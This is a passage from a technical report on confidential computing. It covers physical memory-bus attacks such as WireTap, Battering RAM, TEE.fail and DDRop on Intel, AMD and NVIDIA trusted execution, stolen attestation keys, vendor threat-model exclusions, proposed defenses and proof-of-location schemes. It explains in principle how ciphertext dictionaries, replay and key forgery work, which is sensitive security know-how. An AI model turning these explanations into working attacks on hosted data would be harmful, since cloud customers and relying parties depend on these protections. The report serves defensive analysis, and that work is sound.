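| Prompts and answers | CVM memory | Ciphertext, with visible repeats | Readable |
| Model and session keys | CVM memory | Ciphertext, but some software may leak them | Readable |

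"No direct access" in the first row does not rule out indirect access. Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the CVM effectively undermines the GPU's protection, because the CVM has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who gained control of the CVM could make the GPU copy the weights back out. One who learned only the model key could decrypt a copy of the model file without using the GPU.

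*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes prompts, generated text and weights as protected whenever they are on the CPU, in GPU memory or on the links between them. Newer multi-GPU systems also encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. But the CPU protection fails if an attacker has an interposer on the memory bus, and the protection of GPU memory and the links depends on it.

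### Finding and revoking a stolen key

Intel can revoke a stolen PCK's certificate by adding it to a published list. A relying party that has the current list will then reject any SGX or TDX quote that depends on that certificate, including genuine ones.

Intel used this process after TEE.fail. The researchers had built a bot that created fake attestations with a genuine key from one of their machines. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked relying parties to make sure their copy was newer than 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 2025. It warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and would keep accepting the forgeries. Any relying party with an outdated list would also accept them.

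Some software may not check the revocation list at all. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* reported missing revocation checks in Phala's Rust rewrite of the library that verifies quotes.

#### How anyone would notice

The bot was easy to find because its creators wanted people to know about it, but a thief would keep quiet. Relying parties check quotes themselves, so Intel doesn't normally see the quotes and can't notice when one machine seems to be in a hundred places.

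A relying party that records the machine identifier in each quote may see signs of a stolen key on its own, such as one server appearing at two distant network addresses or running more CVMs than would fit on it. It can then report the key to Intel's product security team. But a thief who uses the key against only one or two victims may never produce such a pattern, and separate victims would have to compare their records to find one.

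Someone could also extract the key from a processor, sell the processor secondhand and use the key months or years later. Elod raised this scenario on Intel's support forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, and asked Intel whether an operator could replace the keys, inspect the server and then lock it up, so that any earlier theft no longer mattered.

An owner can run an "SGX factory reset" in the BIOS, a partial remedy that generates new platform keys and gives the machine a new identity. This helps if relying parties know the new identity and accept only that one. A relying party that accepts any genuine Intel machine will still accept the old key until Intel revokes it or requires newer firmware. A hostile owner could also use a reset to replace a revoked identity, unless Intel refused to register the processor again.

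#### Why an update doesn't fix it

When SGX has an ordinary software flaw, Intel releases a patch and then raises the version it considers up to date. Updated machines get new keys, and the patch prevents attackers from stealing those keys in the same way.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine in current processors. A hostile owner with an interposer can therefore extract the new PCK after every firmware update. Revocation removes stolen keys one at a time, but the processor remains vulnerable for its lifetime.

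#### Secrets that are already out

Revocation also can't recover data that a relying party has already sent. Secret Network faced this problem in 2022, when a different SGX flaw made it possible to extract its master key. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that leaking the key would have exposed every private transaction since the start of that version of the chain. The network stopped registering new nodes that October, but nobody could be sure that an attacker hadn't taken the key earlier.

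After WireTap, Secret Network changed its master key as a precaution, although it had no evidence of theft. The change protects new data from someone who holds only the old key. Old transactions are still encrypted under old keys, and they can't be recalled because many machines hold copies of the blockchain. Secret Network (2026) adds that its enclaves must still be able to decrypt data from earlier keys, so an attacker who breaks into a current enclave could also read the old data.

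### How the networks responded

Secret Network also stopped accepting new nodes and made a list of trusted ones. It planned to admit later applicants by a network vote, except for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which can provide their own evidence of their location. When TEE.fail appeared, Secret Network said these measures already covered the new attack and users didn't need to do anything.

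Phala responded to WireTap by shutting down its SGX machines and moving to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. Its September 30, 2025 announcement described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which forged TDX quotes on DDR5 servers and used them against Phala's own dstack. Phala was right that WireTap had been demonstrated only on DDR4, but TDX used the same deterministic encryption as SGX, and Phala had mistaken the absence of a published DDR5 attack for protection.

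Phala and Secret Network then backed Proof of Cloud, an effort to confirm which TEE servers are in real data centers. The WireTap paper had recommended that networks stop trusting arbitrary machines and require further permission. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to the attacks already had such a restriction or added one. None said it would continue to admit anyone with just a valid quote.

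## Why chip vendors exclude physical attacks

Secret Network, Phala and the other networks had to protect themselves because neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the weakness behind WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Both companies replied that they had never claimed their products would stop an attacker with hardware on the memory bus of a running server, and both had published similar limits years earlier. Critics answer that customers buy confidential computing to keep their data from the cloud provider, but the provider can open the server at any time.

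### Which physical attacks the vendors cover

Vendors exclude only some physical attacks. AMD's security notices still cite Table 1 of its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, which lists 19 threats, two of them involving physical access. One is "offline DRAM analysis", such as a cold boot attack, which AMD says its encryption can block. The other is "active DRAM corruption", in which someone manipulates the memory bus while the virtual machine runs. AMD put this out of scope because, it said, such attacks were "very complex" and required significant local access and resources.

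Table 1 has no entry for an attacker who only listens to the bus of a running server, but AMD cited the table in its reply to TEE.fail, which reads memory without changing it. AMD also stated the exclusion more broadly in that reply, saying that "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Taken literally, that would exclude even the cold boot attacks that AMD says it can block.

Intel's position on SGX dates from a 2021 paper, in which Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the server version no longer protected integrity or freshness against hostile hardware. Intel cited that paper in October 2025 when it declined to assign a CVE number to WireTap or Battering RAM. After TEE.fail, Intel said the new research did not change its position. The following month, it first published its technical paper on memory protection, which lists the limits of each mode.

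Intel had sounded more confident when it introduced TDX. In an early white paper, it said that TDX adds some defense against "limited forms" of physical attack, including capturing, modifying and aliasing memory contents on a live memory interface, but warned that TDX doesn't stop physical replay. Intel also called cryptographic integrity the default mode, whereas De Meulemeester and colleagues later described logical integrity as the default. In the white paper, Intel presents logical integrity as a defense against host software only.

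The table compares the two companies' published positions.

| Physical attack | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading modules after power-off | Covered | Covered |
| Recording the bus of a running server | Covered only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Not listed in 2020, declared out of scope in 2025 |
| Altering data on the bus | Partly covered, in cryptographic integrity mode | Out of scope |
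| Replaying old data | Not covered | Out of scope |

Arm leaves more of the decision to chip makers. In its security model for CCA, Arm (2021) lists bus probing and replay among the threats to consider. It sets a minimum level of memory protection for deployments that treat physical attacks as out of scope. Chip makers can add stronger protection. The strongest option combines integrity and freshness, which Arm says prevents all modification and replay. Arm warns that every addition affects performance, and that integrity and freshness also take up memory.

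Arm's minimum does not require a separate key for each protected virtual machine. On a chip that met only the minimum, an attacker with a suitable interposer might be able to replay one customer's ciphertext into another virtual machine and have the processor decrypt it. Battering RAM did this to SGX enclaves, which also share a key.

#### NVIDIA's promise about interposers

NVIDIA comes closest to promising protection from interposers. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "protection against basic physical attacks" as one of three main goals, meaning that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". NVIDIA gave the same goal in an earlier white paper on the H100. Both papers include basic physical attacks and replay in their scope and exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks.

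NVIDIA can support this promise for the PCIe link, where it encrypts traffic and rejects replayed messages. It can't support it for DDR memory, because it relies on the CPU vendors, Intel and AMD, to protect data there. Both exclude most or all of what an interposer can do from their threat models. NVIDIA repeated the promise in August 2025, a month before the Battering RAM and WireTap papers appeared.

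### Why AMD fixed BadRAM but not Battering RAM

BadRAM and Battering RAM both use memory aliasing to make a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation. AMD released firmware to stop BadRAM but said it planned no mitigation for Battering RAM.

Part of the explanation is who can carry out each attack. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS, the hypervisor and other host software as malicious and possibly working together. A malicious BIOS could create BadRAM's aliases without physical access to the server, and so could ordinary host software if a module's SPD chip was unlocked. Ignoring BadRAM would have left open a software attack of the kind SEV-SNP is supposed to stop. Battering RAM needs a circuit board under the memory module, so AMD could point to the bus manipulation entry in Table 1.

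AMD gave the BadRAM researchers a different explanation, which was that the attack was cheap and the fix relatively easy. Battering RAM is also cheap, but a startup check can't detect it, so the ease of the fix probably mattered more than the low cost of the attack.

Intel similarly distinguishes software attacks from hardware attacks. Johnson and colleagues wrote that the original SGX encryption stopped attacks in which software changes a memory module's settings so that writes don't persist. Intel's firmware now locks those settings at startup. DDRop has the same effect on writes, but Intel excludes it because it uses an interposer.

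### The case for the exclusion

Guaranteeing freshness for terabytes of memory would reduce speed and capacity for every customer, including the many who have no reason to fear a physical attack. Large data centers also have guards, locks and cameras. Asad and colleagues write that physical attacks require a different and much more expensive kind of defense, which the company hosting the hardware generally provides.

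Most attackers are also remote. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used hypervisor can attack thousands of servers from another country, whereas an interposer affects one memory module and somebody has to install it by hand. A remote hacker can't use any of the four interposer attacks without help from someone at the server. A TEE that stops remote attackers therefore removes a large part of the risk, even if it doesn't stop interposers.

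This argument is weaker for attacks that steal attestation keys, because a single stolen PCK can do harm far beyond the server it came from.

The exclusion predates the recent attacks, so Intel and AMD did not invent it to avoid blame for them. AMD published Table 1 in January 2020, and Intel first published the SGX paper in March 2021, more than four years before Battering RAM. In its white paper, AMD also warns readers to treat every feature described there as a goal, not a guarantee.

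Intel's refusal to assign a CVE number is easier to dispute. Many companies rely on automated lists of CVEs to learn about security problems and can easily miss a flaw that has no number. The argument for refusing is that customers expect a patch to follow a CVE, and no update can replace the encryption engine in a processor they already own.

#### Have criminals or spies used these attacks?

By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly reported any of these attacks outside research demonstrations. The notices from Intel and AMD mention no victims. DDRop, published in September 2026, was another laboratory demonstration.

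The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. Neither customers nor Intel would normally notice a passive interposer or a stolen key, and an operator that attacks its own servers is unlikely to report it. The published designs are also new, so attackers have had little time to copy them.

#### The argument from difficulty

AMD's 2020 claim that bus attacks take significant resources is less convincing now that an interposer can cost as little as $50. AMD also reasoned that the attacker needs physical access to the server, which is still true. In its notices on Battering RAM and TEE.fail, AMD again excludes physical attacks but does not repeat the claim that they are difficult.

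### What the vendors tell customers

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) acknowledged that the attacks require physical access, but wrote that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He had earlier described the appeal of TEEs as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. On that view, a cloud provider shouldn't be able to see a customer's data even though it owns the machine.

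The vendors have encouraged this view. Johnson and colleagues begin their paper on dropping the integrity tree by saying that most hardware owners would like to tell customers, "you don't have to trust us". Intel says in its TDX white paper that customers do not have to trust the cloud platform's operators. In its SEV-SNP white paper, AMD gives protection from the cloud administrator as a reason to isolate virtual machines. Singh, in the AMD slides *SEV-SNP Overview*, recommends the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted".

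NVIDIA goes further in its promotional writing. In a post about the H100, it lists physical attacks among the risks that remain in virtualized systems, then presents its confidential computing as a solution. It also advertises protection from "unauthorized access or modifications from the platform provider". In a later post about its Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA concludes that organizations can secure their AI workloads "without compromising on performance", but it bases this on speed tests, which don't measure which attackers the protection stops.

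Most of these statements are defensible if the reader also knows the limits. According to Singh's slide, SEV-SNP protects against a malicious hypervisor "in specific ways", and Intel's warning about replay is on the same page as its remark about operators. But a customer needs to know a lot about memory encryption to see that the replay warning weakens the promise about operators.

Even specialists have read the scope more generously than the vendors now do:

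- *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022) adopts the adversary model of SEV-SNP, then describes an attacker with physical access who can snoop on the bus. Table 1 did not rule that out by name, so this was a reasonable reading at the time.
- *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) also assumes an attacker with physical access, but it excludes attackers who build a dictionary of ciphertexts. TEE.fail used such a dictionary against Intel.
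- Cheng and colleagues describe TDX as assuming that adversaries may probe buses. The one physical attack on memory contents that they say TDX can't stop is rolling memory back to an earlier state.

Phala made a more serious mistake when it moved its network to TDX to defend against bus attacks. If researchers and infrastructure companies misjudge the limits of these protections, ordinary customers comparing cloud services probably will too.

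### Whom customers still have to trust

How much the exclusion matters depends on which attacker a customer fears. Confidential computing is still useful against a hacker who takes over the hypervisor or an administrator who works remotely. But a cloud provider, as a company, has everything an interposer attack requires.

A customer who worries about the provider, or about a government that can compel the provider to cooperate, therefore still depends on the provider's rules for who may open a server. Customers of ordinary clouds rely on similar administrative controls, which confidential computing was supposed to make less important.

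Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one", presumably AMD, which makes the processor and certifies its keys. But they also leave physical defense to whoever hosts the hardware, so the customer has to trust at least two parties, including the host, which is often the one the customer wanted to exclude.

Intel's notice on WireTap and Battering RAM advises relying parties to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". The advice is sound, but an attestation report doesn't help customers follow it. They have to learn about a platform's physical protection some other way, usually by asking the provider.

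The exclusion also assumes that the server under attack is the one the customer chose. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass off a different server as genuine, however well guarded the customer's own data center is. Cheng and colleagues count attacks on attestation as in scope for TDX, because a forger could set up a counterfeit TEE to collect confidential data. TEE.fail makes this forgery possible through a physical attack, which Intel puts out of scope.

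### Products that do resist physical tampering

The same vendors defend against physical attackers where protection adds less overhead or where they can't assume the machines are guarded. Intel's original SGX, for example, used a counter tree to protect 96 MB of data on ordinary desktops and laptops.

Intel also kept replay protection on the link between processors in today's multi-processor servers. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that this link is exposed outside the processor package and "therefore open to attack". The memory bus is also exposed, but protecting it from replay would have added much more overhead.

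Arm requires stronger protection for its most trusted code, the monitor, than for customers' data. The monitor has to run entirely from on-chip memory, where an interposer can't reach it. Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support*, which covers a widely used version of the monitor, is stricter than Arm's rule. It forbids the firmware from keeping its data in external memory, even with integrity protection, except for the table that records which memory belongs to whom. Customers' virtual machines have to use external memory because they are far too large to fit on the chip.

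Hardware security modules, which banks and certificate authorities use to store signing keys, offer much more thorough protection. The stronger models wrap the circuits in a mesh of fine wires and erase the keys if someone cuts into it. This is practical because the device holds only a small amount of data and nobody needs to open it for repairs. A server may have dozens of memory modules, and technicians must be able to replace them when they fail.

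*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was also building protection against tampering into the back of the silicon in some of its chips. The article pictured a Versal Gen 2 chip, from a family that manufacturers build into products such as vehicles and industrial equipment. Manufacturers lose control of those products once they sell them, so AMD can't rely on a data center's guards and locks to keep attackers away from the chip.

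## Defenses in the processor, the memory and the software

Sealing a small chip against tampering is much easier than protecting terabytes of memory in slots that technicians have to reach. A defense for servers also has to address two separate weaknesses, and many defenses fix only one. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the same data always produces the same ciphertext. BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop work because the processor accepts outdated data or data that someone changed through another address.

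### Encryption that changes with every write

The original SGX resisted eavesdropping with counter-mode encryption, which *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) also describes for AI accelerators. The processor XORs the data with a "one-time pad" made from the address and a version number that changes with every write. The pad doesn't depend on the data, so a processor that already has the version number can compute the pad while the data is on its way from memory.

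The version numbers take time to fetch, though. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) compared counter mode with AES-XTS, the deterministic method in today's servers, by simulating a four-core machine. AES-XTS ran 5.4% faster on average, and 11.6% faster for programs that use memory heavily, even though only the AES-XTS system included replay protection. A few programs ran faster in counter mode because their version numbers mostly stayed in the cache.

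Counter mode is also dangerous if the version numbers sit unprotected in ordinary memory. An attacker can put an old version number back, and the processor will then encrypt new data with a pad it has already used. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two pieces of data, the pad cancels out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = (*P*₁ ⊕ pad) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ pad) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Anyone who knows *P*₁ can then work out *P*₂. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) calls this a counter replay attack and points out that counter mode needs integrity checks even to keep data secret. Without those checks, counter mode would stop WireTap and TEE.fail but give an active attacker a new way to decrypt memory.

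### Trees that reach a terabyte

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is the only one of these processor defenses that customers can buy for TDX today. Its authentication code contains no version number, so DDRop could leave an old line and its old code in place. Including a version number fixes this, as long as the processor can verify that the number is current.

Early designs built a tree of checks over all of memory. A later design, the Bonsai Merkle tree, covers only the version numbers, and SGX adopted the same idea.

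Newer trees also pack more counters into each 64-byte line. SGX stored eight, whereas recent designs fit 64 or 128 by keeping most counters very short and giving extra bits to those that need them. For 1 TB of memory, the arithmetic is:

| Counters per line | Levels in the tree | Memory for the lowest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12 | 128 GB |
| 64 | 6 | 16 GB |
| 128 | 5 | 8 GB |

So storage is no longer much of an obstacle, but speed still is. In simulations by Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, a system with a 64-counter tree lost about a sixth of its speed on average compared with one using AES-XTS and no replay protection. In the worst benchmark, it ran at about a third of the speed of their own design, which uses no tree. A tree for AES-XTS, which has to cover authentication codes instead of counters and has only eight branches per node, caused a 38.8% slowdown.

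Real trees might do somewhat worse. The simulation assumed that the short counters never overflow, and the machine had only 16 GB of memory, so its tree was shorter than the tree that a terabyte would need.

#### Replacing most of the tree

*SecScale* (2024) keeps SGX's counter tree for a small region and uses that region to protect everything else. For 512 GB of memory, the region stores about a million authentication codes, which take up 8 MB. Each code covers 512 KB of memory through lower levels of codes stored in ordinary memory. Checking data takes at most four additional memory accesses.

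Toleo, the design by Dong and colleagues, drops the integrity tree and stores the version numbers in a separate trusted memory device. The device's memory and control logic share one sealed package, and an encrypted link connects it to the processor. An attacker can still replay data in the ordinary DIMMs but can't roll back the version numbers, so the check on replayed data fails and the processor shuts down.

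Trusted memory is expensive, so the researchers shrank the version numbers in two ways:

- Programs tend to write to neighboring addresses equally often. Toleo usually needs only 12 bytes to record the versions for a 4 KB page, while SGX's separate 56-bit numbers would take 448 bytes.
- Only 27 bits of each 64-bit version go into the trusted device. Those bits start at a random value and stay hidden, so an attacker can't tell when an old value has come around again.

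On average, the device needs 4.27 GB per terabyte of data. A single 168 GB device could serve a rack with 28 TB.

Across 12 simulated programs, encryption and authentication codes slowed execution by 18% on average. Adding freshness protection slowed execution by only another 1–2%, though it slowed Memcached, which accesses scattered memory locations, by another 11%. Most of the 18% slowdown came from fetching the authentication codes. Intel's integrity mode avoids those fetches, so a combination of the two designs might be considerably faster.

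These results weaken the argument that freshness is impractical for terabytes of memory. But they come from simulations, and building Toleo would require a new trusted chip and changes to the processor.

Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a server processor that would restore freshness checks or encrypt the same data differently on each write, and Arm leaves the choice to chip makers.

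### Why microcode can't add these defenses

Microcode is a small set of updatable instructions that tells a processor core how to carry out its more complicated operations. An update can, for example, change how a core enters an enclave or turn off a faulty feature, but it can't change the design of the encryption engine, because the engine is a fixed circuit between the caches and the memory bus.

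That circuit has to be very fast. One DDR5 module running at 4,800 million transfers per second can deliver 38.4 GB, or 600 million lines, each second, and the processor has to decrypt them all without running a program for each one. Counter mode would also need circuits to fetch and update version numbers, and a tree would need protected storage on the chip for its root. Firmware can turn on a mode the designers built in, such as cryptographic integrity, but it can't add circuits.

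The Battering RAM researchers also confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw, SecurityWeek reported. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

### Putting the memory inside the processor package

An interposer needs a slot or exposed wires. If the DRAM sits in the same package as the processor, the connections between them are microscopic and buried. Dong and colleagues say that tampering with them would almost certainly destroy the device. NVIDIA relies on the same protection for GPU memory.

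One such processor is Intel's Xeon Max, introduced in 2023 for scientific computing, which has 64 GB of memory in its package and can run without any DIMMs. But 64 GB is small for a cloud server, and Dong and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to replace 28 TB of ordinary memory this way. The buyer also has to choose the capacity when ordering the processor, because a technician can't add memory later. A failed memory chip may mean replacing the whole package.

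A server could combine both kinds of memory, but the hypervisor normally decides where a CVM's pages go. The processor would have to stop the hypervisor from putting private pages in the DIMMs, and the attestation report would have to show the customer that this rule was in force.

InvisiMem, an earlier design, puts all data in memory packages that are separate from the processor and contain their own logic, and it encrypts the traffic between the packages and the processor. It also encrypts the addresses and sends dummy messages at a constant rate, so a listener can't tell when a program uses memory or which addresses it uses. It is therefore one of the few designs that would stop the MEMBUSTER attack by Lee and colleagues, which needed only the addresses. In the Toleo simulations, InvisiMem slowed programs by 29% on average.

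### Protecting the link to an ordinary module

SecDDR keeps removable DIMMs but adds a small security circuit to the chips that store error-correcting codes. At startup, the processor checks each chip's certificate and sets up a shared secret key with it. The processor and the chip then both count every read and write.

To write a line, the memory controller computes an authentication code from the data and address, then encrypts the code with a pad derived from the key and the current count. The chip removes the pad and stores the code. On a read, the chip encrypts the stored code with a new pad, and the processor removes the pad and checks the code. The design handles each kind of interference differently:

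- **Replayed data:** the recorded code carries an old pad, so the check fails.
- **A discarded write:** the controller's count goes up but the chip's doesn't. Their pads no longer match, and all later reads fail. This would stop DDRop.
- **A redirected write:** the controller sends an encrypted checksum that includes the address. The chip compares it with the address it received and rejects a mismatch. This would stop Battering RAM.
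- **A write changed into a read:** reads use even counts and writes use odd ones, so the two sides fall out of step.

In simulations by Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, this defense was less than 1% slower than encryption without replay protection. The circuit is inside the memory chip, so an attacker can't get around it by tapping the module's own wiring.

The checksum that catches redirected writes is only 16 bits long, so a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding. The researchers estimate that an attack on one channel would take 1,385 years, because the attacker would have to space out the attempts so that they look like natural errors. But a hostile operator has no reason to investigate errors, so the processor would have to count them itself and shut down the protected workloads.

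SecDDR also does not change how data is encrypted, so with AES-XTS a listener could still build a dictionary of ciphertexts. Counter mode would fix this, and in tests a version of SecDDR that uses it performed within 3% of counter-mode encryption without replay protection. Either version needs new memory chips and memory controllers, and customers would have to trust the memory manufacturer's keys as well as the processor maker's.

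CXL, a standard for attaching extra memory and accelerators to a server, already has optional link encryption that also detects tampering and replay, but it doesn't cover ordinary DIMM slots. A CXL memory device may contain ordinary DRAM behind its own controller, and the wires between them would need separate protection.

### What software can do

Until new hardware arrives, programmers can try to keep recognizable secrets out of memory. This is harder than rewriting one function.

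Signing code can still leak its nonce after the lookup table is removed. *CipherGuard* examines ECDSA code in OpenSSL 3.0.2 that has no table and processes the nonce one bit at a time. A variable called `pbit` holds the current bit, and the compiled code writes it to memory because there are too few registers to hold everything. The listener then needs a dictionary of only two ciphertexts. The compiler adds this write, so checking the source code may not reveal it.

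Some signing code hides its nonce *k* by using *k* + *c*·*n* instead, where *c* is random and *n* is the number of steps after which the curve's points repeat. This gives the same signature and helps against attackers who need to average many measurements, but not against someone who reads every slice, because dividing the result by *n* leaves *k* as the remainder. With *n* = 23, *k* = 9 and *c* = 2, the code uses 55, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.

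#### Adding randomness before each write

Masking works better. To store a secret *P*, the program picks a random mask *M*, writes *P* ⊕ *M* to the usual address and stores *M* elsewhere. It uses a new mask for each write, so even an unchanged secret gives a new ciphertext. *Cipherfix* adds masking to compiled programs and keeps each mask at a fixed distance from its data, so the program can find it quickly.

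*Zebrafix* fills half of each 16-byte encryption block with data and half with a counter, so it doesn't need a new random number for every write. The counter changes with each write, which keeps a block's ciphertext from repeating for 2^64 writes. The program must write both halves together, or an attacker may see the data change separately from the counter.

The counter also has to start at a random value, because on Intel's servers an attacker can build a dictionary in another enclave at the same address. If the counter always started at zero, the attacker could prepare only 33 entries for each of the nonce's 52 slices, or 1,716 in total.

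Both methods slow programs down and, according to *Obelix* (2025), double the memory that the protected data needs. *CipherGuard* adds masks during compilation or keeps secrets in vector registers, and programs took 1.76 to 3.10 times as long on average, depending on the method. *CipherGuard* also reports that programs took 2.4 to 16.8 times as long with Cipherfix. Obelix, which also hides which code is running, made programs hundreds of times slower.

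A threefold slowdown may be acceptable for a signature that takes a fraction of a millisecond. Intel could harden its own attestation enclaves this way and distribute them as software. The WireTap researchers also suggest encrypting the signature inside the quote, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker who learned the nonce would then still lack the signature, which is also needed to compute the key. This works only if the attacker can't pose as the recipient and decrypt the signature.

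#### Why this doesn't protect a whole model

A recent server core has about 2 KB of vector registers, which is enough for several keys but not for a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, which takes up 140 GB. Masking would add another 140 GB and extra work every time the program read a weight. The existing tools are also meant for cryptographic code, which follows a fairly fixed path. They find secrets partly from test runs, so they can miss code that the tests never reach.

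Masking all the weights would bring little benefit, because an eavesdropper can't build a practical dictionary for them. Masking the key that decrypts the model file makes more sense.

An active attacker can get around masking. The masks are in the same memory as the data, so the attacker can replay both. DDRop's debug attack gives the hypervisor the masks and the masked data in plaintext. Forging a launch measurement doesn't involve the customer's program, so no change to that program can prevent it.

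### Sealed enclosures and visible interposers

Hardware security modules instead keep attackers from reaching the wires. The highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, requires an enclosure that detects attempts to get in from any direction and erases the keys. It also requires protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. A battery keeps the sensors working when the device is unplugged. One sensor monitors temperature because extreme cold could preserve keys in memory after the power is cut.

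A large server is much harder to seal because it produces far more heat and needs a steady flow of air. A false alarm could also shut down every customer's workload. Cutting the power is enough to erase the memory encryption key, but attestation keys are harder to erase because Intel and AMD derive them from secrets fused into the chip. A server that responds to tampering would need to keep at least one essential attestation secret in storage that it could erase.

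Many servers have a switch that records when someone opens the lid. It normally reports to management software that the operator controls, so it helps an honest operator catch an intruder but doesn't help a customer who distrusts the operator. A sealed enclosure has the same limitation if the operator can legitimately open and reseal it.

An honest operator has some chance of noticing the attacks. Someone has to shut the server down and remove a module, which leaves a gap in its activity log. Monitoring software could also detect WireTap and TEE.fail because they slow the memory bus, but not DDRop, which runs at full speed. The WireTap paper suggests requiring higher bus speeds, which would force attackers to buy better equipment. Inspecting the memory slots would reveal any of the interposers, unless the attacker had already copied an attestation key and removed the hardware.

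### The defenses against the five attacks

The table shows whether each defense would stop the attacks by itself. Entries for designs that nobody has built are inferred from how the designs work. Intel's cryptographic integrity gets "Partly" for Battering RAM because it blocks the theft of enclave data, but an attacker could still redirect a new write and leave an old line and its valid authentication code in place. The enclosure entries assume that the operator can't open the server. BadRAM gets "Partly" there because software can still rewrite an unlocked SPD chip.

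| Defense | BadRAM | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail | DDRop | Available for servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup alias check | Stops | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Intel's cryptographic integrity | Stops | Partly | No | No | Partly | On some DDR5 Xeons |
| Counter-mode encryption alone | No | No | Stops | Stops | No | No |
| Counter mode with codes and a counter tree | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Not for large memories |
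| Toleo | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | No |
| SecDDR with AES-XTS | Stops | Stops | No | No | Stops | No |
| SecDDR with counter mode | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | No |
| All memory in the processor package | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Only in small capacities |
| Software masking | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Research tools |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Partly | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Mainly for security modules |

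## Proving where a machine is and who owns it

Until server makers build better memory protection, customers have to rely on attackers being kept away from the machines. But an attestation report doesn't show where a machine is or who runs it.

A company that rents servers from a cloud provider usually knows who owns them, but its users cannot check. Rezabek and colleagues give the examples of a genomics firm, an AI inference provider and an online bank that run CVMs on a reputable cloud.

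### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, someone uses valid evidence from one machine to vouch for work done on another. For example, if a cloud provider publishes a signed certificate for each server it owns, an attacker can start a TEE on a machine at home, get a genuine attestation report from it, and attach one of the provider's certificates. Both documents are authentic, so a relying party that checks the two signatures, but not whether they concern the same machine, will accept them.

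Rezabek and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, the "mix-and-match" attack. Here the proof of location comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer starts with and signs them on request. The attacker runs the CVM at home and forwards its TPM requests to a server in a real cloud. Including a random number in the request doesn't prevent this, because the attacker forwards the number too. Comparing software hashes may not help, since two servers running the same software have the same hashes.

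A proof of location therefore has to be tied to the particular processor that signed the attestation report.

### What each proposal ties together

#### AMD's keys for cloud providers

AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) ties an attestation report to a cloud provider. AMD keeps a secret seed for each provider that registers with it. The provider requests a VLEK for a particular machine and installs it. The AMD Secure Processor then signs reports with the VLEK instead of the chip's own key, the VCEK. The relying party can use AMD's certificate for the VLEK to identify the provider, but not the chip.

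*TEE Anchor* points out that AMD intends VLEKs for cloud providers, so a bank or university with its own servers probably couldn't get one. VLEKs also work only on SEV-SNP.

#### Intel's ownership endorsements

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney of Intel, 2026) proposes a standard format for it. The statement contains the machine's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which also appears in Intel's certificate for the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The relying party checks that the two PIIDs match.

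These endorsements are signed by the owner or someone acting for the owner, not by Intel, so the relying party has to decide in advance whose signatures to trust. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking POEs.

#### Public lists of chips

Google already offers a similar check for its own cloud. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a relying party looks up the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), another identifier in the PCK certificate, in a public registry. If the machine is Google's, the record gives its zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.

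Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number into the quote, so a quote from one virtual machine can't pass for another's. Someone with a stolen PCK could forge this hash, but not the PPID.

Flashbots has added Google's check to its verification software. It would prefer POEs, which any hosting company could issue.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Phala and Secret Network backed after the 2025 attacks, keeps a shared registry that links Chip IDs to physical sites. Its members collect evidence for each machine, for example by visiting it or attaching tamper-evident radio tags. *TEE Anchor* reports that a majority of members must approve an addition, while iExec's *Proof of Cloud* reports that all of them must.

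This gives the relying party an outside check on the hosting company, but each machine takes a lot of work. zkVerify (2025), which checked the proofs from one of the alliance's attestation ceremonies, wrote in December that a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks.

#### Data Center Execution Assurance

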